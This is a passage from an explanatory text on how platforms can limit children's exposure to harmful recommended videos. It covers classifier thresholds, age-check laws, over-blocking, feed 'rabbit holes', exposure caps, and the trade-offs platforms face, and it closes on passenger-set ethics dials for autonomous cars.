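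The unsuitable videos that a classifier misses can also make up a larger share of what children watch than of the videos available. About 0.11% of the videos left by the strict classifier are unsuitable, so a child who watched 10,000 of them at random would see about 11 unsuitable ones, compared with 41 after the lenient classifier. But a recommender favours videos that hold attention. If that made the missed videos three times as likely to appear as other videos, the child would see about 32 after the strict classifier and 122 after the lenient one. A platform that measured its classifier on a random sample would then underestimate how many unsuitable videos children see.

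Classifiers also depend on the standard they were trained to apply. Internal Meta research, which Reuters described in October 2025, found that the company's existing tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts that its researchers thought might be inappropriate for teenagers. The researchers were not surprised, because Meta had built those tools to find posts that broke its general rules. The tools were not designed to flag posts that are allowed for adults but bad for a 13-year-old.

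### Removing, demoting or warning

Once a classifier has estimated the probability p that a video is unsuitable, the platform has to decide what to do with it. Let H be the harm of showing an unsuitable video and B the loss from withholding a suitable one. Withholding is better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + H)

If showing a minor an unsuitable video would be 99 times as bad as withholding a suitable one, the platform should withhold any video with a probability of being unsuitable above 1%. If it would be three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. The platform can therefore set different thresholds for different kinds of content, and does not have to treat the classifier's judgement as certain.

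Withholding is a filter, and a platform can apply it to children alone so that adults still see the video. Demotion is closer to a weighted penalty. If a platform halves the score of the slasher film with 95 predicted minutes, the score falls to 47.5, below the animated adventure's 70, so the child sees the adventure first. But if the best alternative had only 40 predicted minutes, the slasher film would still come first. In an endless feed, a lower position may only delay when the child sees the film.

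Demotion suits uncertain cases because a child can still find a suitable video that the classifier has misjudged. However, demotion is less accountable than removal. Uploaders can see that a video has been removed and appeal, but they may never find out why nobody watches a video that has dropped from tenth place to thousandth.

A content warning lets viewers decide whether to see the material. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand, but did not make the material less upsetting or lead people to avoid it. Most participants were adults, and a warning seems even less likely to deter a curious 13-year-old. Warnings are therefore weak protection against seriously harmful material, although they may help someone who already knows what they want to avoid.

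Ofcom's children's code combines these treatments. It recommends that platforms keep the most serious content out of children's feeds, and either exclude the second group or give it less prominence. To do this, it recommends highly effective age checks for services that have a feed children can use, allow such content and have a medium or high risk of it. The Act itself requires these checks only for the most serious group, and only where a service's own terms don't prohibit that content. A service that bans suicide content in its terms therefore doesn't have to check ages for that purpose, even if it fails to find much of the content. Breaking the Act can lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*.

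The European Commission published guidelines on minors in July 2025, under the Digital Services Act. They recommend private accounts by default, age checks against reliable documents for services such as pornography, and age estimation for some lower-risk services. They also advise platforms to base children's recommendations more on what children say they want and less on how they behave. This advice affects the recommender's objective as well as its constraints, since a child may watch a frightening video to the end without wanting another. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform meets its legal duty to protect minors. Small companies are mostly exempt.

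In September 2024, Instagram began placing users under 18 in Teen Accounts, which are private by default, limit messages from strangers and apply stricter content settings. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. In October 2025, Instagram said it would model the content standard for these accounts on the American PG-13 film rating. The Motion Picture Association objected because its raters watch whole films, while Instagram relies largely on software to classify posts. A film rating may help parents understand the standard, but they can't learn from it how often the software meets that standard.

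### Keeping children off the service

A government can avoid the need to classify videos by barring children from the service. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The rule depends on the age check, because a child who gets past it may receive an adult's feed.

Meta barred access to 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year of Australia's social media ban, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). One child can hold several accounts or open new ones, so the count doesn't measure how many children stopped using the platforms. Surveys give a better indication. Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, found that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on at least one of the restricted platforms it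 had assessed fell from 52.4% before the ban to 42.1% in March and April 2026. But 81.5% had used at least one of these platforms in the previous four weeks, as EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports.

At least 39% of the children therefore used a platform but did not report having an account. Some may have watched without logging in, and others may have used a parent's or sibling's account. Neither group would get the protections of a teen account.

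Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a smaller survey with similar results. Of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group in February 2024. The survey took place in July 2026, so it may have missed a later improvement. In December, the responsible minister said tougher penalties had forced companies to lock out more teenagers, according to Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026).

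The UK plans a similar limit. On 8 December 2026, the government laid regulations before Parliament that would require highly effective age checks to keep under-16s off certain platforms from 26 May 2027. Parliament still has to approve them (Smalley, *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*, 2026). DCMS, the department in charge, expects the regulations to cover TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Snapchat, among others, but not messaging, music or educational services (*Childhood first*, 2026). It also promises further rules by May to stop platforms from offering features such as infinite feeds to people without accounts, which would partly address the gap that the Australian survey found.

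Supporters of a bar can argue that if platforms can't classify content reliably, keeping children away also protects them from classification mistakes. But a bar that works also withholds every suitable video on the platform, including, in the example of a million videos, the 931,000 that even the strict classifier lets children see. It also doesn't protect children on other sites. Ofcom found that almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age checks, and that some of these sites gained visitors after others introduced checks.

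### Testing the protections

The UK's rules have not yet clearly reduced children's exposure to harmful content. In Ofcom's survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, 70% of those asked in March and April 2025, before the new duties took effect, remembered seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 73% in November and December. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) reports the same conclusion for the first nine months of the new duties.

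The survey records only whether a child saw any harmful content, so it can't detect a fall from 30 harmful videos a month to three. It also relies on memory, and publicity about the law may have made children better at recognising such content. On a different question, the share of children who said they had seen something inappropriate that upset them, scared them or made them uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24%. Ofcom warns that the evidence doesn't establish what caused any of these changes.

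Children encounter harmful content mainly through their feeds. According to STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'*, 35% of the children said they had come across harmful content in a personal feed, compared with 37% before the duties. Only 1% had searched for it (Our Safer Schools, 2026), so blocking search terms would miss most of this exposure. Recalled exposure rose by nine percentage points on TikTok, to 53%, but fell from 38% to 31% on Facebook, according to the Lisbon Council's *Service associated with recalled exposure to harmful content*.

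Ofcom disputes TikTok and YouTube's claim that their feeds were already safe for children, according to *Ofcom warns TikTok and YouTube remain unsafe for children* (Shah, 2026). In July 2026, Ofcom was investigating whether TikTok did enough to protect children from harmful content (Tate, 2026, *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*).

Researchers can also test a platform by posing as a child. For *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, used accounts in the name of a 15-year-old girl between November 2024 and March 2025. After using the accounts to engage with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression, the charity judged 97% of 300 recommended videos on Instagram Reels and 96% of 242 on TikTok to be harmful.

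Those percentages apply to a child who has already shown an interest in such material, not to an average teenager. That child may be the one most at risk, so the test still matters, but the results also depend on the charity's definition of harm. The tests took place before Ofcom's code came into force. Meta disagreed with the findings and called the method limited. TikTok said the findings did not reflect real people's experience, and that it proactively removed over 99% of content that broke its rules.

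The charity's criticism could be right even if TikTok's figure is accurate. Companies usually calculate such a proactive rate as the share of removed content that they found before a user reported it. Suppose 20,000 harmful videos exist and a platform removes 10,000, of which it found 9,900 before any report. Its proactive rate is 99%, but half of the harmful videos are still on the platform. The rate also doesn't cover videos that the rules allow but that a child should not see.

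*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) tested Instagram's safety tools one at a time. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, worked on the review with academic researchers and campaign groups including the Molly Rose Foundation. They used test accounts to check 47 tools:

| Result | Tools |
|---|---|
| Worked as described | 8 |
| Reduced harm, with limitations | 9 |
| No longer available or ineffective | 30 |

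The tool that blocked searches related to suicide and self-harm, for example, was easy to get around. Meta said that the review repeatedly misrepresented its efforts and misstated how the tools worked, and that teenagers in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. Both sides could be partly right, because the review shows whether a determined tester can defeat each tool, while Meta's claim concerns average outcomes. The count also gives a minor tool as much weight as the main content setting and includes tools that Meta may have replaced.

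Neither method measures the proportion of videos shown to real children that are unsuitable, which is the figure a designer most needs. A platform could estimate it by having independent reviewers label a random sample of the videos it shows to users it knows to be children. If 2 in 1,000 videos are unsuitable, a sample of 1,000 is too small for a reliable estimate, because about 14% of such samples will contain no unsuitable videos. In a sample of 100,000, the reviewers would expect to find about 200, and could usually detect a fall of a third in the proportion. The sample would also need to include accounts of uncertain age, because it would otherwise miss children whom the platform has mistaken for adults.

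### Blocking too much

Stricter settings can hide a great deal of useful material while catching little more of what is harmful. Richardson and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, using filters of the kind that schools and libraries install:

| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health information blocked |
|---|---|---|
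| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

Moving from the least to the most restrictive setting blocked another four percentage points of the pornography, but about 17 times as much health information. Current classifiers are far better at using context, so these figures no longer apply. The pattern is likely to persist, though, because the last few unsuitable items to be caught are often those that most resemble suitable material, such as a video about recovering from an eating disorder.

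The errors also affect some groups more than others. In 2017, YouTube's optional Restricted Mode hid many ordinary videos by or about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. After complaints, the company corrected its filter and made 12 million more videos available in that mode, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ content. In January 2025, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that Instagram had been hiding search results for terms such as "gay" and "lesbian" from teenagers. Meta said it had restricted the terms by mistake.

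In these cases, a false positive can do more harm than wrongly withholding a film. A teenager who can't ask their parents about contraception or their sexuality may have no other private source of information. They may also conclude that the subject is shameful, or turn to a site with no protections. For such material, B in the formula above is large, so the platform should require a higher probability of harm before withholding it.

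The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children's freedom to seek and receive information, and also calls for guidelines to protect them from harmful material. The UN committee that interprets the convention advised in 2021 that content controls should balance protection against children's other rights. A single rule for everyone under 18 strikes this balance badly, because a 17-year-old needs access to far more than a seven-year-old. Reddit, the discussion website, has challenged the Australian limit in Australia's highest court. A government lawyer told the court in November 2026 that the limit was a modest and justified curb on political expression.

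Age checks also put people's privacy at risk, including that of adults. Platforms can't identify children without checking at least some adults, and Ofcom expects many adults to need a check under the UK's planned limit. In October 2025, Discord, a chat service, said that hackers had obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a supplier that had handled appeals about age. People who worry about such a leak may avoid lawful material that they don't want linked to their name.

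Defenders of the checks reply that a service doesn't need a copy of a user's passport, because a separate company can check the document, confirm that the user is over 16 and delete the image. According to Smalley, the UK's privacy regulator reviewed 14 age-check providers in 2026 and concluded that verification was possible without threatening people's privacy. This answers the objection to collecting the data in principle, but the protection still depends on each provider deleting the data as promised.

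Platforms can reduce over-blocking without leaving the most harmful videos in place. They can exempt trusted health organisations from automatic filters, set different limits for younger and older children, and test how often their classifiers wrongly flag recovery stories or LGBTQ videos. They also need a quick way to correct mistakes, including mistakes about a user's age. Ofcom found that many of the 32 services it studied had no appeal process for age checks, and only six could provide figures on how many appeals had succeeded.

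## Limiting harm that builds up over a feed

Reviewers who label videos one at a time could approve every video in a feed that, as a whole, is bad for the person watching. One video about loneliness may comfort a teenager, while 200 in an evening may make them feel worse. A filter that checks each video separately can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't account for what the teenager has already seen. Designers need either a limit on the feed as a whole or a different objective.

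### How a feed narrows

Suppose 5% of the videos in someone's feed are sad, and they watch each sad video 1.5 times as long as any other. Each day, the recommender gives sad videos the same share of the feed as they had of the previous day's watch time. If today's share is s, tomorrow's is:

1.5s / (1.5s + 1 − s)

| Day | No limit | 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 10% |
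| 3 | 15.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 10% |
| 7 | 47.3% | 10% |

A 10% cap on sad videos first limits the feed on day two. At 200 videos a day, the user sees about 335 sad videos over the first seven days without the cap and about 135 with it.

The user's taste never changes in this model. They always watch sad videos 1.5 times as long as other videos, but the recommender responds to each day's watch time by showing more of them, and after two weeks 94% of the feed is sad. Even when sad videos make up only 10% of the feed, they account for 14.3% of the watch time, so the cap has to limit them every day. If the platform lifts the cap, their share starts growing again.

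Real recommenders also show people things unrelated to their past behaviour, which can stop the share of sad videos from growing. If half the slots always keep the original 5% of sad videos and the other half follow watch time, the overall share levels off at about 9%, below the cap. But for someone who watches sad videos three times as long as other videos, it levels off at about 31%. A feed that is safe for most users can therefore still show far more distressing material to the few who watch it longest.

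### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes the same loop as the model, in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and considers it harmful when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image.

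The Commission alleges that TikTok did not properly assess how its recommender could lead people into rabbit holes, and that its measures against them were inadequate. Officials told reporters that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Investigators deliberately studied videos, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, so a filter for prohibited content would let them through.

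The European Commission wants TikTok to redesign its feed. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) lists the Commission's examples of changes, including relying more on what users explicitly say they want, no longer using viewing time to choose recommendations, making the controls easier to find and regularly testing the algorithm.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The company can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

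Outsiders can't yet check much of the case. Martin reports that mental-health and design specialists helped the Commission study some 20,000 videos, but the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. Its public summary includes no estimate of how many users fall into rabbit holes.

The allegation about risk assessment is easier to examine because TikTok publishes a report on its risks. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds that TikTok acknowledges the danger in its 2025 report. The report describes "Concentrated Content", which follows the rules but may affect wellbeing when people view it repeatedly. TikTok's main protection is "dispersion", which means avoiding recommending a series of similar videos on such themes, but TikTok doesn't say in the report how much repetition it tolerates.

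TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many rule-breaking videos it removes. Isola points out that removals don't measure repetition among the videos TikTok allows. A platform could remove every prohibited video and still fill someone's feed with permitted videos about weight loss.

### Evidence from real feeds

Researchers often look for these loops with test accounts. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) summarises Amnesty International's tests, in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. The tests show that the feed can narrow quickly, but not how often this happens to real children, who may get bored, search for something else or close the app.

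Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University used a more controlled method in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They copied one TikTok account's viewing history into several new accounts so that they could change one behaviour at a time. They ran five experiments each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. For the first 200 recommendations, the accounts watched videos on the topic. Over the next 200, some skipped those videos and others marked them "not interested". In the last 200, some accounts started watching the topic again.

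Skipping videos on a topic and pressing "not interested" both reduced the topic's share of the feed, and the button usually worked better. But when accounts started watching the topic again, many of their feeds filled up with it. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with betting.

For cooking, that may be what the user wants, since people change their minds. It is more worrying for someone trying to avoid diet videos, who may watch a few in a weak moment and find the feed full of them again. The experiment did not include sad videos, and its accounts followed fixed rules, unlike real users.

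Data from real users suggest that loops vary widely in strength. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) used donated viewing histories to estimate that users' interests explained 30% to 50% of the first 1,000 recommended videos. That range is closer to the model's half-and-half feed than to the one that follows watch time completely.

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths et al., 2024) compared the TikTok feeds of 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The feeds of those with a disorder contained about 44 times as many videos that promoted eating disorders. The study can't show whether the illness led them to watch such videos, the feed made the illness worse, or both, but it does show that the people exposed to these videos are mainly those who are already unwell.

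Feedback loops can also fade. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave automated YouTube accounts the histories of real users with strong political preferences, then switched the accounts to moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while those on the home page took longer. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* concerns politics, so its results may not carry over to someone who is depressed and keeps watching.

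Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had viewed in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the review found 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles without breaking TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke them. A perfect filter for prohibited videos would have removed fewer than 760 and left about 5,500 on those themes. The review covers one person and can't establish what part the feed played in his death.

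### Caps, breaks and resets

This table compares the remedies under the model. The reset happens once, on day four, and returns the share of sad videos to 5%. In the last row, the user's own ratings replace half of the watch-time signal, and sad videos score 0.8 times as high as others on those ratings.

| Remedy | Sad share on day 7 | Sad share on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | Over 99% |
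| 10% cap | 10% | 10% |
| Never two sad videos in a row | 47% | 50% |
| One reset | 15% | Over 99% |
| Half the slots ignore watch time | 9% | 9% |
| Half the signal from users' ratings | 12% | 78% |

An exposure cap is the only one of these remedies that sets the limit directly, but it is also the most intrusive, because somebody has to decide which themes to count and how much is too much. A bereaved person may want half the videos in their feed to be about grief, and people with depression may find support in each other's videos. A cap on the share of sad videos also lets people who watch more see more of them. At 10%, someone who watches 50 videos a day can see five sad ones, and someone who watches 540 can see 54. A limit on the number would protect the heaviest users better.

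Caps also depend on a classifier recognising the videos. Suppose it misses a fifth of the sad ones. The cap holds the videos it detects at 10% of the feed, but the share it misses keeps growing with watch time and reaches nearly 14% by day seven. This happens without any change in the classifier's error rate, because the recommender learns that this user watches the videos the classifier misses. The platform's figures then show sad videos at the 10% limit, although they make up almost a quarter of the feed.

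Breaking up a sequence is gentler, because it changes the order without excluding anything. But a rule against two sad videos in a row allows up to half the videos to be sad, so it would permit day seven's 47%. A rule that spaces sad videos at least ten apart would have nearly the same effect as a 10% cap. The number missing from TikTok's report matters because "dispersion" could describe either rule.

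Breaks can also interrupt the session. Shorter sessions reduce the number of sad videos a person sees, even if the share of sad videos in the feed stays the same. In an earlier preliminary finding from February 2026, the European Commission called for TikTok to introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and to disable infinite scroll over time.

Resets leave the decision to the user, who may recognise an unpleasant feed better than any classifier can. But a reset clears the user's history without changing the recommendation rule, so the same feedback loop starts again. Resets also require people to notice the problem and look for the control, and someone absorbed in distressing videos may be the least likely to do so. Kaplan and colleagues describe TikTok's "not interested" button as hard to find, because users have to open the share menu or long-press the video to reach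 it.

### Enforcing a cap with Lagrange multipliers

Because a single penalty for sad videos won't reliably keep every feed at 10%, a platform can adjust the penalty for each feed until that feed meets the limit. This is the Lagrange method from the five-video example.

Suppose a feed has ten slots. Three sad videos have predicted watch times of 1.9, 1.7 and 1.5 minutes, and plenty of other videos have predicted watch times of 1 minute each. Without a limit, all three sad videos are shown, and the feed's total predicted watch time is 12.1 minutes. To allow only one, the software raises the penalty on sad videos to, say, 0.8 minutes. The first then scores 1.1 and stays, while the second scores 0.9 and drops out. The limit lowers the total to 10.9 minutes, a loss of 1.2 minutes, or about 10%. For a user whose sad videos all had predicted watch times of 1.1 minutes, a penalty just above 0.1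 would be enough to enforce the limit.

*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a large recommender that uses this method to give a limited share of its slots to exploratory items, which might interest a shopper but are less likely to lead to a sale. The software adjusts each item's score according to how tight that limit is. Items that score above a set level get full exposure, those between zero and that level get a proportional share, and those below zero get none. If the level is 0.4, for example, adjusted scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 give exposures of 100%, 50% and 0%. This calculation is too slow for live feeds, so the engineers simplified it to a yes-or-no choice for each item.

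In tests on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, the whole system raised the click rate by 2.98% and the exposure of novel items by 11.46%. The system included several other improvements, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the budget. The budget applied to exploratory items, not harmful ones, but a feed could count sad videos in the same way if a classifier could identify them.

Limits of this kind also need maintenance. *ACT* (2025), which presents a system deployed on YouTube, explains that unrelated changes, such as a new feature in a prediction model, can push a secondary measure past its limit. The system automates the search for new settings, which engineers would otherwise have to do by hand for each experiment. Without something similar, a limit could stop holding within months even though nobody had decided to relax it.

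### Asking users what they want

The other approach is to change what the recommender maximises, using non-engagement signals such as survey answers, explicit requests for more or less of a topic, and judgements of quality. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop of experts from companies and universities, and concluded that such signals could improve results for platforms as well as for society. Their conclusion is expert opinion, though some participants had seen the results of internal tests that companies rarely publish.

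An experiment on Twitter, now X, supports part of this view. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked users about posts the engagement-based feed picked for them and about the newest posts from accounts they followed. The engagement-based feed contained more angry posts that attacked political opponents, and users did not prefer its political posts. When the researchers reordered posts by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less anger and hostility. However, users may have seen more posts that agreed with their own side, so ranking by stated preferences could narrow a feed.

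Stated preferences are also scarce. People watch hundreds of videos for every survey they answer, so a platform has to predict most of the answers. If it predicts them from watch time, it is again relying on the signal that the surveys were meant to replace. People's reluctance to admit to certain tastes can also distort their answers.

A small weight on stated preferences may change little. In the model, giving the user's ratings a tenth of the weight lowers the day-seven share only from 47% to 39%, while giving them half lowers it to 12%. Martin says the European Union's proposed KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A feed that gave engagement 90% of the weight might comply and still narrow almost as fast as before.

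Disabling viewing time as a signal, as the Commission suggests, would leave other signals in place. If a user also presses "like" on sad videos 1.5 times as often, a feed based on likes would narrow at the same rate. Disabling viewing time would help most where people watch things they don't like, as they may with upsetting videos that are hard to look away from.

### When the objective is at fault

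Whether to constrain a feed or change its objective depends on whether the user wants what it shows. If someone lingers on weight-loss videos but would prefer to see fewer, the objective is wrongly counting attention as approval. A cap on weight-loss videos limits that error for only one subject, and the recommender will repeat it with the next. Correcting the objective helps with every such subject, including trends that nobody has yet thought to restrict.

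If the user wants more of the harmful content, a better measure of their wishes won't help. A teenager with an eating disorder may ask for extreme diet videos and rate them highly. Any limit then has to come from outside the user's preferences.

A cap can also help diagnose whether the objective itself is at fault. If the cap binds for a few people on one theme, the objective probably works well for most users and the cap is a reasonable backstop. If the software has to keep raising the charge, or engineers keep adding themes, the objective is in constant conflict with the cap. In the model, the cap binds every day from day two onwards, which suggests that the objective is the problem.

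A platform could keep using watch time for topics such as cooking and football, ignore it for body image and self-harm, and keep a cap on those sensitive themes in case its other signals fail. This would help answer a platform's possible objection that watch time is its best evidence of what people enjoy, and that ignoring it would make the feed worse for everyone in order to protect a minority. Ignoring watch time for every topic would worsen recommendations for the many people who never press a button. Both the cap and the changes to the objective would depend on a classifier that reliably identifies the sensitive themes.

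### What limits cost a platform

In the model, a 10% cap lowers this user's watch time by about 0.3% on day two and about 15% by day seven, because the uncapped feed has by then filled up with the videos the user watches longest. A two-day test would therefore badly underestimate the loss. However, there may be few users who watch this way. If 2% do, the platform loses about 0.3% of its total watch time. Even that may matter to a company, since Kuaishou's engineers reported a 1.39% gain in time spent as a success.

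Facebook found in 2020 that reducing objectionable content could also reduce use, as Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported in the *New York Times* article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020). Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and trained software to predict the answers. When it strongly demoted the posts predicted to be "bad for the world", people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but use did not fall, and Facebook adopted it.

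Facebook in effect reduced harm as far as it could without losing visits, rather than maximising use within a limit on harm. A weighted penalty makes this easy, because a company can lower the weight until the penalty no longer reduces visits.

More recent field experiments have used browser extensions to change people's feeds from outside the platforms. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Participants spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and what they wrote became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic content arouses curiosity, so people may click on it without being better off.

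In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 users for ten days before the 2024 US election, moving hostile political posts up or down instead of hiding them. Moving these posts down made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up had the opposite effect. Seeing more of them also made people sadder and angrier at the time. Rates of liking and reposting did not change significantly, although this doesn't rule out a fall in time spent.

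In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect on opinions, possibly because people kept seeing posts from accounts they had followed while the algorithm was on. If sad feeds work the same way, correcting a recommender may not undo its effects, because people may still follow the accounts it led them to.

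None of these experiments tested a cap on sad or body-image videos, and most participants were adults. The experiments also changed one person's feed at a time. If a platform changed everyone's feed, creators might make different videos, which could increase or decrease the loss in the platform's objective.

Limiting one theme in a feed is unlikely to improve average wellbeing much. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025), people paid to leave Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 US election improved by only 0.06 standard deviations on an index of emotional state, compared with people who left for one week. The figure for Instagram was 0.04. Limiting one theme will probably do less for the average user than removing the whole feed. These averages don't rule out a large benefit for a small group. If 2% of users improved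 by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations.

Any loss to the platform may also shrink over time. *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), by analysts at Meta, describes a long test in which Facebook sent some users only a few of their most relevant notifications. Use fell at first but recovered over the following months, and both use and satisfaction ended higher than before. If Facebook had stopped the test after a few weeks, it would have rejected a change that helped both its users and its business. Notifications are not a feed, but the result is a reason to test feed limits for months.

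Long tests of a protection create an ethical problem because some users have to go without it. In 2021, TikTok introduced a change to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld it from about 10% of its American users, some 15 million people, for up to a year. Stanciuc reports that TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed was less "sticky", and that Chase Nasca's account was in the group without the change. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, two US senators accept that testing for effectiveness is common, but object to the focus on engagement and the inclusion of minors. TikTok responded that it continues to invest significantly in safety and proactively removes content that breaks its rules (quoted in Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*).

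New York's attorney general alleges that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of people who tried to reset their feeds a version of the tool that did nothing (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). The company allegedly compared them with users who got the working tool, to measure time on the app and advertising revenue. TikTok has broadly denied the state's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

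A platform can hardly tell whether a limit works without a comparison group. But the platform can measure distress as well as revenue, leave minors out of the test, and end it early if the unprotected group does worse. If it needs evidence about minors, it can give all of them the basic protection and compare a 10% cap with a 5% one.

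## Deciding who sets the limits

At present, companies mostly decide the weights, caps and thresholds in autonomous vehicles and recommender systems. Passengers, parents, the public and lawmakers also have claims to make these decisions. The possible decision-makers differ in what they know, what they stand to gain and who gets hurt if they choose badly.

### The passenger and the ethical knob

Passengers who could die in a crash have an obvious claim to a say in how the car responds. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial with three settings. On "altruist", the car sacrifices its passengers to save others. On "egoist", it sacrifices others to save its passengers. On "impartial", it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. If the passengers are in no danger, the dial has no effect and the car takes the path that kills the fewest people.

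Because real crashes involve probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. The passenger's life has a weight of x, between 0 and 1, and another person's life has a weight of 1 − x. If swerving endangers the passenger and going straight endangers a pedestrian, the car swerves when:

x × P(passenger dies) < (1 − x) × P(pedestrian dies)

| Weight x | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it goes straight | Weighted harms | Choice |
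|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 and 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 and 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 and 0.28 | Straight |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 and 0.05 | Straight |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198 and 0.01 | Straight |

In the last row, the car spares its passenger a 2% risk by taking an action that is certain to kill a pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this and want legislators or courts to limit how far the dial can turn.

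Part of their case for the dial is legal. A driver who kills someone to save their own life can sometimes plead necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, so the defence may not apply. A passenger who sets the dial takes over the decision and may be able to plead necessity, although they may still owe compensation and would probably pay more for insurance. This also moves responsibility away from the manufacturer, which has far more influence than the passenger over whether the car gets into such a situation.

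Gogoll and Müller (2017) argue that the state should impose the same setting on everyone. Pan (2022) summarises their example in *Autonomous cars*. Three people travel in two cars, one alone and two together, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. The cars meet in a crash that will kill everyone in one of them. If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both protect their own occupants, the people in either car may die, and the average is 1.5 deaths.

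To see why people would still choose the selfish setting, suppose that either car is equally likely to be the one that can decide the outcome. A traveller called Johanna then has these chances of dying in such a crash:

| | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna is selfish | 17% | 50% |

Johanna cuts her risk by about 17 percentage points by choosing the selfish setting, whatever the others do. The others have the same reason to choose it, so everyone ends up with a 50% risk when they could all have had 33%. In this prisoner's dilemma, no one can reach the lower risk by changing only their own setting, so Gogoll and Müller want a rule that binds every car.

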